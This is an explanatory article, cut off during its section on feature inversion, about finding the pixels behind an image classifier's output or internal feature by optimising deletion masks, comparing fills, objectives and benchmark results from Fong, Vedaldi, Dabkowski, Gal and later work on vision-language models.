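# Finding the Pixels Behind a Neural Network Feature by Deleting the Rest, and the Choice of Replacement Values

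## What does it mean to delete pixels and keep a feature?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "beagle" or "tennis ball", usually with a probability. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of numerical weights learned from labelled examples. The weights do not show which part of a photograph led to its label. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) use the word attribution for finding the parts of an input that are responsible for a model's output. In one family of attribution methods, researchers delete as much of the image as they can without changing a chosen response of the network, and treat the remaining pixels as responsible for that response.

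The chosen response may be the network's final output or a set of numbers from partway through the network. "Delete" still needs a definition, because every pixel in a rectangular grid has some value.

### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe a typical convolutional network of the period, which they trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each a 7 by 7 grid of learned weights, across the crop in steps of two pixels. At each position it multiplies the weights by the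 pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so a high sum marks a place where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative sums to zero, keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and normalises the contrast.

The output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each grid, called a channel or feature map, records where in the image one learned pattern occurs and how strongly. Four more convolutional layers follow, each processing the output of the layer below in much the same way. The patterns become more complex in higher layers. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in layer 2, and whole objects such as keyboards and dogs in layer 5. The top convolutional layer has 256 channels of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. It is followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last of these produces one number for each class.

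That last number is the class score, S_c for class c. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

"Class score" can mean the number before or after this step. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred the unconverted score when searching for images that raise it, because a class probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

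The numbers that a layer puts out are its activations. A feature, as the word is used here, is the activations of a network at one intermediate layer, or a chosen part of them, for a given input. All 9,216 numbers of the top convolutional layer are a feature in this sense, and so is one of its channels. (In statistics, and in part of the literature on explanation, "feature" means an input variable such as a patient's age.)

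*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a different design that many newer networks use. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a patch token. An image of height H and width W with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196. In the base version each token holds 768 numbers. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token to encode where the patch came from, and puts an extra "class token" at the front of the sequence. Each of its 12 layers uses an operation called self-attention to update every token using all the others, and the classifier takes the final state of the class token as input. A feature of such a network may be the class token, one patch token or all of the tokens together. A patch token can depend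 on the whole image from the first layer on, unlike an activation in a convolutional layer, which depends only on a limited window of the image.

### Saliency maps and the gradient

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a chosen network response. The oldest common kind for deep networks uses the gradient. For an image x₀, Simonyan and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel value, w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀. Each pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of w across its three colour channels. The map takes very little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network. High values mark the pixels that need to change least to change the score most.

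The map describes the effect of tiny changes, however, and deleting a pixel is a large change. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give the extreme case of a linear classifier f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, whose gradient is w for every image. Its map for a photograph of a robin would be identical to its map for a blank wall. Fong and Vedaldi think the problem is smaller but still present in deep networks, which are not linear, and that it is one reason gradient maps look diffuse and highlight irrelevant areas.

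### Something has to stand where the pixel was

Deletion methods work with a mask m, a map with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. The network then receives the masked image

x·m + r·(1 − m)

in which x is the original image, r is the replacement value, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where m is 1 the original pixel passes unchanged, where it is 0 the network receives only r, and a pixel with m = 0.3 is three parts original to seven parts replacement. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, write the same formula with an "alternative image" in the place of r. Fong and Vedaldi tried an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. Their blur departs slightly from the formula, since the mask sets how strong the blur is at each pixel and does not mix a sharp copy with a blurred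 one.

The formula requires a choice of r. Multiplying the image by the mask and adding nothing still sets r to zero, which is black in raw pixel values and the average colour if preprocessing has subtracted the average. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classification when all others are masked, meaning multiplied by zero. This choice also arises with inputs other than images. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 explanation methods into one scheme and find that each requires a choice of how to remove an input variable, followed by choices of which model behaviour to study and how to summarise the effect.

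A photograph with a grey hole in it can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images in the network's training data, and the network's response to it may be unreliable. Fong and Vedaldi describe a related class of inputs, called artifacts, as images that have a negligible probability of occurring in normal operation but can cause nonsensical outputs. Masked images can be artifacts. The fill can also suggest content of its own, as a green patch may suggest grass.

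How much a deletion removes is a separate matter from how many pixels it covers, and information theory supplies the units. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain its value is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight options has 3. (For continuous quantities, an integral over a probability density replaces the sum, and the result can be negative.) The mutual information between X and Z is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Z, I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), and it is zero when the two are independent. Here X is the original content of a deleted region, across many images, and Z is the fill. A fixed grey or independent noise has zero mutual information with that content. A blurred copy has more than zero because the coarse shapes and colours survive. Two masks that delete the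 same area can therefore remove very different amounts of information. Even with a grey fill, some information about the region remains in the image, because the surrounding pixels often reveal what was there.

### Necessary pixels and sufficient pixels

A mask can test whether a region is necessary or sufficient for the network's response. The region is necessary if deleting it makes the response collapse, and sufficient if the response survives when everything else is deleted. Fong and Vedaldi named the searches for necessary and sufficient regions the deletion game and the preservation game, respectively. The aim in both is to find the smallest region that has the effect.

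The preservation game and the deletion game can select different pixels. Suppose a photograph shows two similar dogs side by side and the network gives "beagle" a probability of 0.95 (the numbers are invented). Deleting the left dog lowers the probability to 0.93, deleting the right dog lowers it to 0.92, and deleting both lowers it to 0.02. Each dog is therefore sufficient for a high probability, but neither is necessary. The preservation game keeps only one dog, and which one may depend on small differences in pose or on where the search started. The deletion game has to remove both dogs, because the probability stays high if either one remains.

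Dabkowski and Gal show a real example with a photograph of several seals. The smallest sufficient region they found contains part of one seal's face, with the whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident in "seal" on that fragment, although a person would have trouble recognising it. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the class was much larger and included all the evidence for seals. Newer networks behave in the same way. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) ran a preservation method on fourteen ImageNet photographs with several objects of one class, such as rows of monitors and clusters of apples. The masks covered only one or a few of the objects, while a gradient-based method highlighted all the visible ones. Trędowicz and colleagues rightly regard this as the correct result for a test of sufficiency, but a pixel outside a sufficient mask may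 still have contributed to the response on the full image. The mask shows only that the response can occur without that pixel, given the pixels the mask keeps and the particular fill.

If restoring original pixels never lowered the response, every region whose removal destroys the response would have to overlap every region sufficient to produce it. Otherwise, a sufficient region would remain intact after the deletion and preserve the response. But in real networks, restoring pixels can lower the response. In an example from Fong and colleagues, the best 15% or so of a porcupine photograph produced a higher class score than the whole photograph, so some of the remaining pixels had been lowering the score.

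Which pixels are responsible depends on the response being measured. If the response is a feature, the two dogs may no longer be interchangeable. Each activation in a convolutional layer corresponds to a place in the image, so deleting the left dog changes the activations on the left even if the class score hardly changes. A mask that has to preserve the whole feature would need to keep both dogs. Consistent with this, Trędowicz and colleagues report that, on the same images and network, masks that preserved a class probability concentrated on the parts that distinguish the class, while masks that preserved the patch tokens spread across the object.

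### The first tests by hand

Zeiler and Fergus ran the best-known early deletion test. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball with it. They also recorded the total activation of the layer 5 channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered image, which gave them a saliency map for a feature as well as one for a class. The two maps could differ. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

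Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked instead how little of an image a network needs. Their network sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene. They divided each image into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the image. What was left just before that point was roughly the minimum needed. When they used segments that people had drawn around objects, the bed remained in 87% of bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%, and the bookcase remained in 96% of bookstore images. They removed segments by editing the image in gradient space, a computer graphics technique that works on the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the fill was already more than a flat colour, although Fong and Vedaldi later described this step as graying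 out segments.

The same paper has a finer test for single units inside the network. Zhou and colleagues placed random patches of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions on each image and measured how much a unit's activation changed. The network's design allows a unit in the last pooling layer to respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected it in practice averaged 72 pixels wide.

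Both kinds of test go wrong on the two dogs. Covering one dog at a time with a square causes no drop anywhere, so the map is nearly blank even over the dogs that produced the label. Stepwise removal does find a sufficient dog, but the order of removal determines which one, and removed segments are never restored. Checking every combination is impossible in practice, because a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels and so 2^50,176 possible keep-or-delete masks. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) classes the exact search as NP-hard for both sufficient and necessary sets, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Fong and Vedaldi avoided this search by letting the mask take values between 0 and 1 and improving all of them at once by following the gradient.

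## How does an optimised mask find the pixels behind an output?

The search follows the derivative of a response f with respect to the mask. For the masked image x·m + r·(1 − m), the chain rule gives its value at pixel u:

∂f/∂m(u) = ⟨∇f(u), x(u) − r(u)⟩

Here ∇f(u) is the gradient of the response with respect to the three colour values at u, measured at the current masked image. The angle brackets denote the dot product of this gradient with the difference between the original and replacement colours. Fong and Vedaldi show that when r is zero and the mask still keeps everything, the result is the gradient map multiplied by the image, so even a linear classifier gets different maps for a robin and a blank wall. Because the derivative depends on the replacement value, it is zero for any pixel that already matches its replacement colour, whatever that pixel contributes to the response.

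One derivative still describes only the effect of a tiny change, so Fong and Vedaldi adjust the mask slightly, run the network on the newly masked image, compute the derivative again, and repeat this 300 times. This search covers large deletions and the joint effect of deleting several regions, which a sliding square cannot test. All their experiments use class scores from the network's output rather than the activations of an intermediate layer, and a mask that has to preserve a whole layer's feature needs a different objective.

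### Three operators and two objectives

Fong and Vedaldi's constant and noise operators apply the masking formula directly. The constant operator uses an average colour as the fill, and the noise operator uses Gaussian noise drawn separately for each pixel. The blur operator replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve whose width depends on the mask, up to a maximum of σ₀ = 10 pixels, which blurs the photograph heavily.

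The 2017 paper has an error in its blur formula. It sets the width of the bell curve at pixel u to σ₀·m(u), so a mask value of 1 gives the strongest blur and 0 leaves the pixel sharp, the reverse of the constant and noise operators in the same equation. In their 2019 paper, Fong and colleagues use a width of σ_max·(1 − m(u)), which is consistent with those operators and is the version to use when 1 keeps a pixel. To save computation, they prepare a stack of progressively blurrier copies of the image and interpolate between them at each pixel.

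With Φ(x; m) for the masked image and f_c for the probability of class c, the deletion game becomes a minimisation:

minimise over m: λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m))

The sum measures how much of the image the mask deletes, and λ is the price of each deleted pixel. The preservation game has the signs the other way round:

minimise over m: λ Σ_u m(u) − f_c(Φ(x; m))

In this version the price applies to the pixels that the mask keeps.

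### Artifacts and the cures for them

When a mask has a free value at every pixel, an optimiser can use it to draw a faint pattern on the photograph as well as to delete parts of it. With a constant fill, a mask value of 0.95 moves a pixel 5% of the way towards the average colour, and varying such small amounts from pixel to pixel creates the pattern. Neural networks are known to react strongly to some patterns of this kind, so drawing one often lowers the class probability with a smaller change to the mask than removing the object would require.

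Fong and Vedaldi give two examples from GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. In the first, they used all three operators together to search for a mask that suppressed the top five predicted classes for a photograph of a cup. The optimiser added structured swirls along the cup's rim. In the second, they used a constant colour as the fill for a photograph of a pole against the sky. The optimiser left the pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. GoogLeNet misclassified both altered images. Dabkowski and Gal produced a similar mask for a photograph of a tabby cat. Its changes were almost too faint to see, but they eliminated the correct prediction.

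Such a mask is a true finding about the network, but it does not locate the evidence that the network uses on ordinary photographs. To exclude these masks, Fong and Vedaldi restrict the search in three ways:

- They optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, enlarge it eightfold to 224 by 224 and smooth it with a Gaussian of width 5. The search then has 784 free values in place of 50,176, and it cannot draw detail finer than a cell.
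- They add a total-variation penalty, which charges for differences between neighbouring mask values. Each difference is raised to the power β = 3, so a jump from 0 to 1 between two cells costs 1, while the same rise in four equal steps costs only 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06.
- They shift the image by a random 0 to 3 pixels relative to the mask at each step. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the image then loses its effect.

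Their full objective is:

minimise over m: λ₁ Σ (1 − m) + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m‖_β^β + E_τ[f_c(Φ(x(· − τ); M))]

M is the enlarged and smoothed mask, ∇m is the differences between neighbouring values, and E_τ is the average over the random shifts τ. In the standard runs, λ₁ is 10⁻⁴, λ₂ is 10⁻², the fill is blur, and the Adam optimiser takes 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The search starts from the smallest circle, centred on the image, that when blurred lowers the class probability 99% as much as blurring the whole image would.

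These restrictions reduce artifacts but do not rule them out. Fong and Vedaldi list the same λ₁, λ₂ and β for the run that left marks in the sky as for their standard runs, so the penalty weights alone did not prevent artifacts when the fill was a constant colour. They prefer blur because it makes sharp contrasts harder to create, though this does not establish that blur is neutral in other respects.

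### The 2017 tests

The most direct test measures how large a region must be blurred to suppress a class. Fong and Vedaldi thresholded the saliency maps of several methods at a series of levels and drew the tightest box around what remained. They then blurred the inside of the box and measured GoogLeNet's probability for the class. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average for suppression of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. This is good evidence that the optimiser finds small regions whose blurring suppresses the class. It is weaker evidence that the masks are better explanations, because the test uses the same network and the same blur as the optimisation, and the competing methods were not fitted to either.

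Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks depend on blur, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They smoothed the masks further, cut them into plain keep-or-delete masks at thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and replaced the deleted pixels with blur, noise or a constant colour. With all three fills, the class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose. A mask that relied only on fine detail or one kind of fill would probably have failed this test. But a higher threshold also deletes more of the image, and the paper gives no matching curve for other regions of the same size, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from deleting the right pixels.

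Some of the individual cases are stronger evidence because anyone can repeat the edit. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask selected a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the class probability more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked through the ImageNet photographs for that class, which appeared to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box over it raised the class probability from 0.717 to 0.850. They also tested a hunch about animals' eyes and feet on 3,558 photographs from 76 classes, with those parts marked. In every class, the masks deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet on average, by a wide margin for tigers and by very little for bison.

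The masks did less well on two standard benchmarks. In one, weakly supervised localisation, a saliency map is used to draw a box around the main object, without any training on boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area that the two cover together. On about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the masks had error rates of 43.1% to 44.0%, depending on how Fong and Vedaldi turned the map into a box. The best competing method had an error rate of 38.7%. Dabkowski and Gal later found that a fixed box in the centre of every image, covering half its area, had an error rate of 46.3%. The optimised masks were only about three points better than this box, which ignores the image's content, and their optimisation had started from a centred circle.

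The other benchmark is the pointing game, which comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A method produces a map for an object class that is present in the image, and scores a hit if the highest point of the map lies on an object of that class. Fong and Vedaldi ran it on about 20,000 images from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes:

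| Method | Hits, all images | Hits, difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Gradient | 36.40% | 28.21% |
| Optimised mask (2017) | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10% | 30.59% |
| Occlusion with a sliding square | 44.50% | 36.45% |
| Occlusion with a soft blurred circle | 45.41% | 37.45% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 50.95% | 41.99% |

An image is difficult if it contains at least two object classes and the target class covers less than a quarter of it. Grad-CAM adds up the channels of a late layer, weighted by their gradients. Excitation backprop, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts at the class output and passes shares of it down through the layers. It uses only positive weights and divides each share in proportion to weight times activation. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class", which removes regions common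 to both maps.

The optimised mask scored seven points lower than Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test from four years earlier. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected it to do well, because the smallest region that destroys a class is often only part of the object, such as a dog's face. That explains the localisation errors better than the pointing score, since a point on the dog's face counts as a hit. They attribute the pointing score to very small objects, on which the area and smoothness penalties kept the optimiser from forming a clear mask. The blurred circle, which deletes in the same way but has a fixed shape, scored eight points higher than the free mask, so the blur was not the cause of the weak result and the penalties remained the likely cause.

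### A network trained to draw masks

Dabkowski and Gal, working on the same problem at the same time, objected to optimising a new mask for every image. Each search takes more than 100 passes through the network. They also argue that it overfits to the quirks of a single image, so preventing artifacts takes a strong smoothness penalty, which makes the masks blurry and imprecise. They instead train a second network to produce the mask directly. This network has to work on hundreds of thousands of images, so a pattern that fools the classifier on only one of them is of little use.

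The generator minimises an objective that combines both games:

λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ A(m) − log f_c(Φ(x; m)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(x; 1 − m))^λ₄

TV is total variation and A(m) is the average mask value, which is penalised to keep the region small. The logarithm penalises masks whose kept region no longer supports the class. The last term inverts the mask, so the class probability also has to be low when only the rest of the image remains. If a photograph contains two similar dogs, as in the beagle example, the mask has to keep both to satisfy this term.

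The generator takes an image and a class as input. Its first half is ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015, with its weights frozen. Its second half enlarges ResNet-50's coarse internal maps step by step into a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution. Dabkowski and Gal trained it on 250,000 ImageNet images, with a separate generator for each classifier under study. When they always supplied the correct class, the generator masked the dominant object regardless of the class input. They solved this by supplying a false class 30% of the time. In those cases they penalised only mask area, so the best output was an empty mask.

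Dabkowski and Gal also varied the fill during training. Half the time they used a strong blur, and otherwise a random colour with Gaussian noise. Because the fill was unpredictable, the generator could not rely on the look of any one type, and they report that this greatly improved the masks.

Once trained, the generator produces more than 100 masks per second. Its localisation error was 36.9% with GoogLeNet, against 43.1% for the optimised masks, and 36.7% with ResNet-50. A network that its developers had trained on true boxes had reached 34.3%. Dabkowski and Gal add a measure that needs no fill. They crop the tightest rectangle around the salient region, enlarge it to the classifier's input size and compute

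s = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the rectangle's share of the image area and p is the class probability on the crop. Lower is better. With GoogLeNet the generator scored 0.318, the gradient map 0.451 and boxes that people had drawn around the objects 0.284.

A generated mask is faster to produce than an optimised one, but it is less direct evidence of which pixels the classifier uses. An optimised mask comes from a search on one image and one classifier, while a generated mask is a network's prediction of what that search should return. Because the network was trained on many objects, and its frozen half was trained to recognise them, it could outline a whole dog because dogs usually have that shape, even where the classifier uses only the face. The low localisation error doesn't rule this out, since the benchmark gives better scores to outlines of whole objects. The masks do depend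 on the classifier to some extent, as they were larger for AlexNet, a weaker network from 2012, than for GoogLeNet. A generator with no pretrained half also still produced clear masks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Dabkowski and Gal mention possible biases of the generator as a subject for further study. For a single image, a sensible precaution is to apply the generated mask and check whether the class probability responds as predicted.

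### Fixing the area in advance

In 2019, Fong and colleagues returned to per-image optimisation and criticised the 2017 objective for combining terms that measure different things (probability, area and smoothness) with arbitrary weights. With λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and the area term summed over 784 mask cells, for example, deleting 100 cells adds as much to the objective as a rise of 0.01 in the class probability. Nothing in the problem determines this trade-off, and changing the weights changes the mask. Two masks made with different weights cannot be compared, because neither is the answer to a question stated beforehand. This difficulty was already present in the 2017 experiments, where Fong and Vedaldi used a λ₁ ten times larger for localisation and pointing than in their standard runs.

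The alternative is to fix the area and maximise only the response. For an area a, given as a fraction of the image, Fong and colleagues define

m_a = argmax Φ(m ⊗ x), over smooth masks m with total area a|Ω|

Here Φ is the network's response, m ⊗ x is the image after blurring by the mask, and |Ω| is the number of pixels. The goal is to find which part of the image, for example 10% of it, gives the highest response when everything else is blurred.

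An optimiser that follows gradients cannot easily hold the area fixed. Counting the values close to 1 would require a cut-off for "close", which is another setting to tune. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask, which are a run of zeros followed by a run of ones. The penalty R_a is the sum of the squared differences. For a mask of ten pixels with a target area of 20%, the perfect list has eight zeros and two ones. A mask whose sorted values are six zeros, then 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, has the right total of 2.0, so a penalty on the total would be zero. R_a is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.20, and reducing it pushes the values towards 0 and 1. The penalty's weight matters little here, because Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the run so that the mask meets the constraint almost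 exactly.

Smoothness also becomes a constraint. The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, and this flattens the peaks. A single 1 among zeros, averaged with weights ¼, ½, ¼, drops to ½, and the mask is no longer close to keep-or-delete. Fong and colleagues use what they call a max-convolution:

m(u) = max_v k(u − v) m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the rough mask that the optimiser controls and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off gradually. Each pixel takes the largest value that any nearby bump reaches there. If the bump values are ½, 1, ½, a single 1 in the rough mask stays at 1 and its neighbours rise to ½. Fong and colleagues prove that a value of 1 always stays at 1 and that the finished mask never changes more steeply than the bump. A maximum passes gradient to only one location, so in practice they use a smooth approximation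 that spreads the gradient over several.

To find how much of the image is enough, they repeat the optimisation at several areas and take the smallest one that reaches a chosen response Φ₀:

a* = min { a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀ }

The mask at a* is the extremal perturbation. The main experiments use VGG16, a 2014 classifier, on ImageNet validation images. Optimisation runs for 1,600 steps at each mask area (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image). Φ₀ is the class score of the untouched image, before conversion to a probability. At 5%, the masks often cover one distinctive part, such as an elephant's tusk or a banjo's fretboard. By 20%, they include more of the object.

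The pointing scores improved. These are the results on all images of the test set of PASCAL VOC 2007, another collection with labelled objects, and of the COCO 2014 validation set:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
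| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9% | 90.7% | 49.7% | 58.5% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

RISE covers the image with many random patterns and weights each pattern by the response. Extremal perturbations came first in one of the four columns and second or third in the others. The 2017 masks beat the plain gradient by one point on COCO with GoogLeNet, and the 2019 masks beat it by 14 with VGG16. The networks and image sets differ, but an increase that large suggests that the old penalties had limited the method.

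Fong and colleagues, however, computed the pointing score from a smoothed sum of masks of four different areas, because a single keep-or-delete mask has no highest point. They used smaller areas for COCO than for VOC because COCO's objects are smaller. Zhang and colleagues' pointing game also scores agreement with human labels, so an accurate method would lose points if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

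### Would no smaller mask do?

Fong and colleagues use a single extremal mask to draw a conclusion about every smaller mask. If a* is the smallest area at which a mask reaches Φ₀, then no mask with a smaller area reaches it. This follows from their definitions, but the computed results differ from the defined quantities in several respects.

"No smaller mask" here means no smaller mask that is at least this smooth, with this blur as the fill. A rough mask of smaller area might well reach Φ₀ by creating a pattern, as the swirls on the cup suggest, and the smooth family is meant to exclude such masks.

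It also requires m_a to be the best mask of its area. The optimiser may not find that mask, because it follows gradients on a function with many local peaks and stops after a set number of steps. If the search at 5% falls short of Φ₀, either no mask of that area reaches Φ₀ or the search missed one that does, and the result looks the same in both cases. The search also skips the areas in between, so an extremal area of 20% means that the optimiser failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%, but 15% was not tried. The calculation does give an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area, because the mask it returns is sufficient.

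Later work suggests that missing a better mask is a real risk. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut ImageNet photographs into 64 regions and searched for small sets that preserve a class. They compared greedy search, which adds whichever region raises the response most at each step, with the same search started from a set found by sampling many combinations. Starting from the sampled set raised the average response, measured as the regions return to the image in order, from 0.843 to 0.868 for one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101. The gains are small, but each means that greedy search had missed better sets of some sizes. Even 64 regions allow about 151 billion sets of 10, so Gu and colleagues call their masks "empirical rather than certified", meaning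 the best they found in a limited search. An extremal perturbation is likewise only the best mask that a limited search found.

Fong and colleagues also expected a larger optimal mask to score at least as high as a smaller one when both areas are below a*. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, but the result is weaker than it looks because images with a small a* pass automatically. With the six standard areas, an image whose a* is 5% has no smaller areas to compare, and one whose a* is 10% has only one. The paper does not report how many images these are. The test also leaves out areas above a*, where extra pixels can lower the score, as they did for the porcupine.

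### Masks over channels

The fixed-area method can also mask channels inside a network instead of pixels. Fong and colleagues do this in GoogLeNet, at a layer called inception4d whose output has 528 channels of 14 by 14 numbers. The mask has one value per channel, which multiplies every number in that channel. The rest of the network then computes the class score from the masked activations. For a given number of channels, the optimiser looks for the set that keeps this score highest. Fong and colleagues vary the number from 1 to 528 and take the smallest that reaches the score of the untouched image, which was 25 in one example.

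A list of channel numbers explains little, but two methods make the selected channels visible. One is a heatmap that adds up the selected channels at each location. The other searches for an artificial image whose activations match the selected channels as closely as possible, and compares it with an image made the same way from all the channels. The channel masks are also averaged over all validation images of a class. For some classes, the channel with the highest average responds to patterns that are clearly specific to the class.

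This experiment perturbs a feature and measures the class score. It shows which channels the later layers need to produce the class when deleted channels are set to zero. Because the photograph stays intact, it does not show which pixels those channels depend on. Finding those pixels requires applying the mask to the image and measuring the feature's activation. Fong and colleagues' method allows this because they define Φ(x) as either a class score or a single intermediate activation, but their main image experiments use class scores.

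### Masks for models that answer in words

Researchers have since applied optimised masks to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. An answer has many words and no single class score, so Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) construct a score in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* They compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice, once with the image and once with a fully blurred copy, using the same question and preceding tokens. Most tokens' probabilities hardly change. In "Leonardo da Vinci", for example, the later tokens follow from the earlier ones whatever the image shows. Xing and colleagues leave out the first token of the answer and keep only those others whose log-probability falls by more than a threshold when the image is blurred. The sum of the kept tokens' log-probabilities is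 the response f.

Xing and colleagues adapted their optimiser from iGOS++, a 2021 method that optimises separate masks for deleting and restoring pixels. They use a single mask instead. They optimise it to make f low on the masked image and high on its complement, with penalties for deleted area and roughness similar to those used in 2017. An extra penalty, which starts strong and fades away, stabilises the early search. Separate masks score slightly better but take 19.1 seconds per answer, compared with 7.4 for the single mask.

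They applied the method to three families of open models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian. To score a map, they deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the response fell, then restored them to a blurred image and measured how fast it recovered. On a set of questions about easily confused images, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the method scored 0.366 on deletion, against 0.679 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and 0.811 on restoration, against 0.441 (higher is better). As with the 2017 boxes, the method optimises almost the same quantities that the test measures. The maps changed with the model's image-processing component (p = 0.0008) but not detectably with the size of its language component (p = 0.121).

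The method works only where blurring the image clearly changes the response, since otherwise there is no change for the mask to cause or reverse. Xing and colleagues therefore dropped every question that any of the models could answer with about the same confidence from a blurred image. That left 34% to 47% of the questions in their three main test sets, and their findings about which parts of an image the models use apply to those questions.

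*GLIMPSE* (2025), which proposes a competing method, also describes iGOS++ and its vision-language version as needing too much memory and computation for practical use. Gu and colleagues ran iGOS++ on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and measured about 22 seconds per answer and 35 gigabytes of memory, which engineering work reduced to 18. Their alternative, which uses no gradients, samples masks that keep exactly k regions, runs the model on each, raises the sampling probability of the regions that appear in the best masks, and repeats. It took about 16 seconds and 7 gigabytes.

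They compared the methods on wrong answers to questions about whether an object is present in an image, and counted a repair when a masked image led the model to the right answer. Sampled masks repaired 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The iGOS++ maps repaired 196 and 211, even though they had many attempts per image, one for each size of region taken from the ranking. This is strong evidence that following gradients from one starting point misses masks that would repair the answer, but weaker evidence about which pixels the model relies on. The search tries many masks and keeps the one that makes the target answer most probable, so some repairs may come from a lucky combination of regions and fill, as the marks in the sky did for GoogLeNet.

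## How can the mask be made to preserve an intermediate feature?

A class score is a single number, so an optimiser can push it up or down. A feature at an intermediate layer can contain tens of thousands of numbers, and for most of them nobody knows whether higher or lower would be better. Preserving such a feature therefore requires a measure of how far it has moved from its original values. Research on reconstructing images from a network's activations used this measure before the first optimised masks.

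### Images that share a feature

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's activations for a photograph x₀. Starting from random noise, they then searched for an image that gives the same activations, a technique called feature inversion. If F(x) is the feature for image x, the objective is:

minimise over x: ‖F(x) − F(x₀)‖² / ‖F(x₀)‖² + λ R(x)

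The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, so the first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of activations, divided by the squared length of the original feature. R(x) penalises images that don't look like photographs. One part keeps pixel values in their normal range, and the other is total variation, the same kind of smoothness penalty that Fong and Vedaldi later put on masks.

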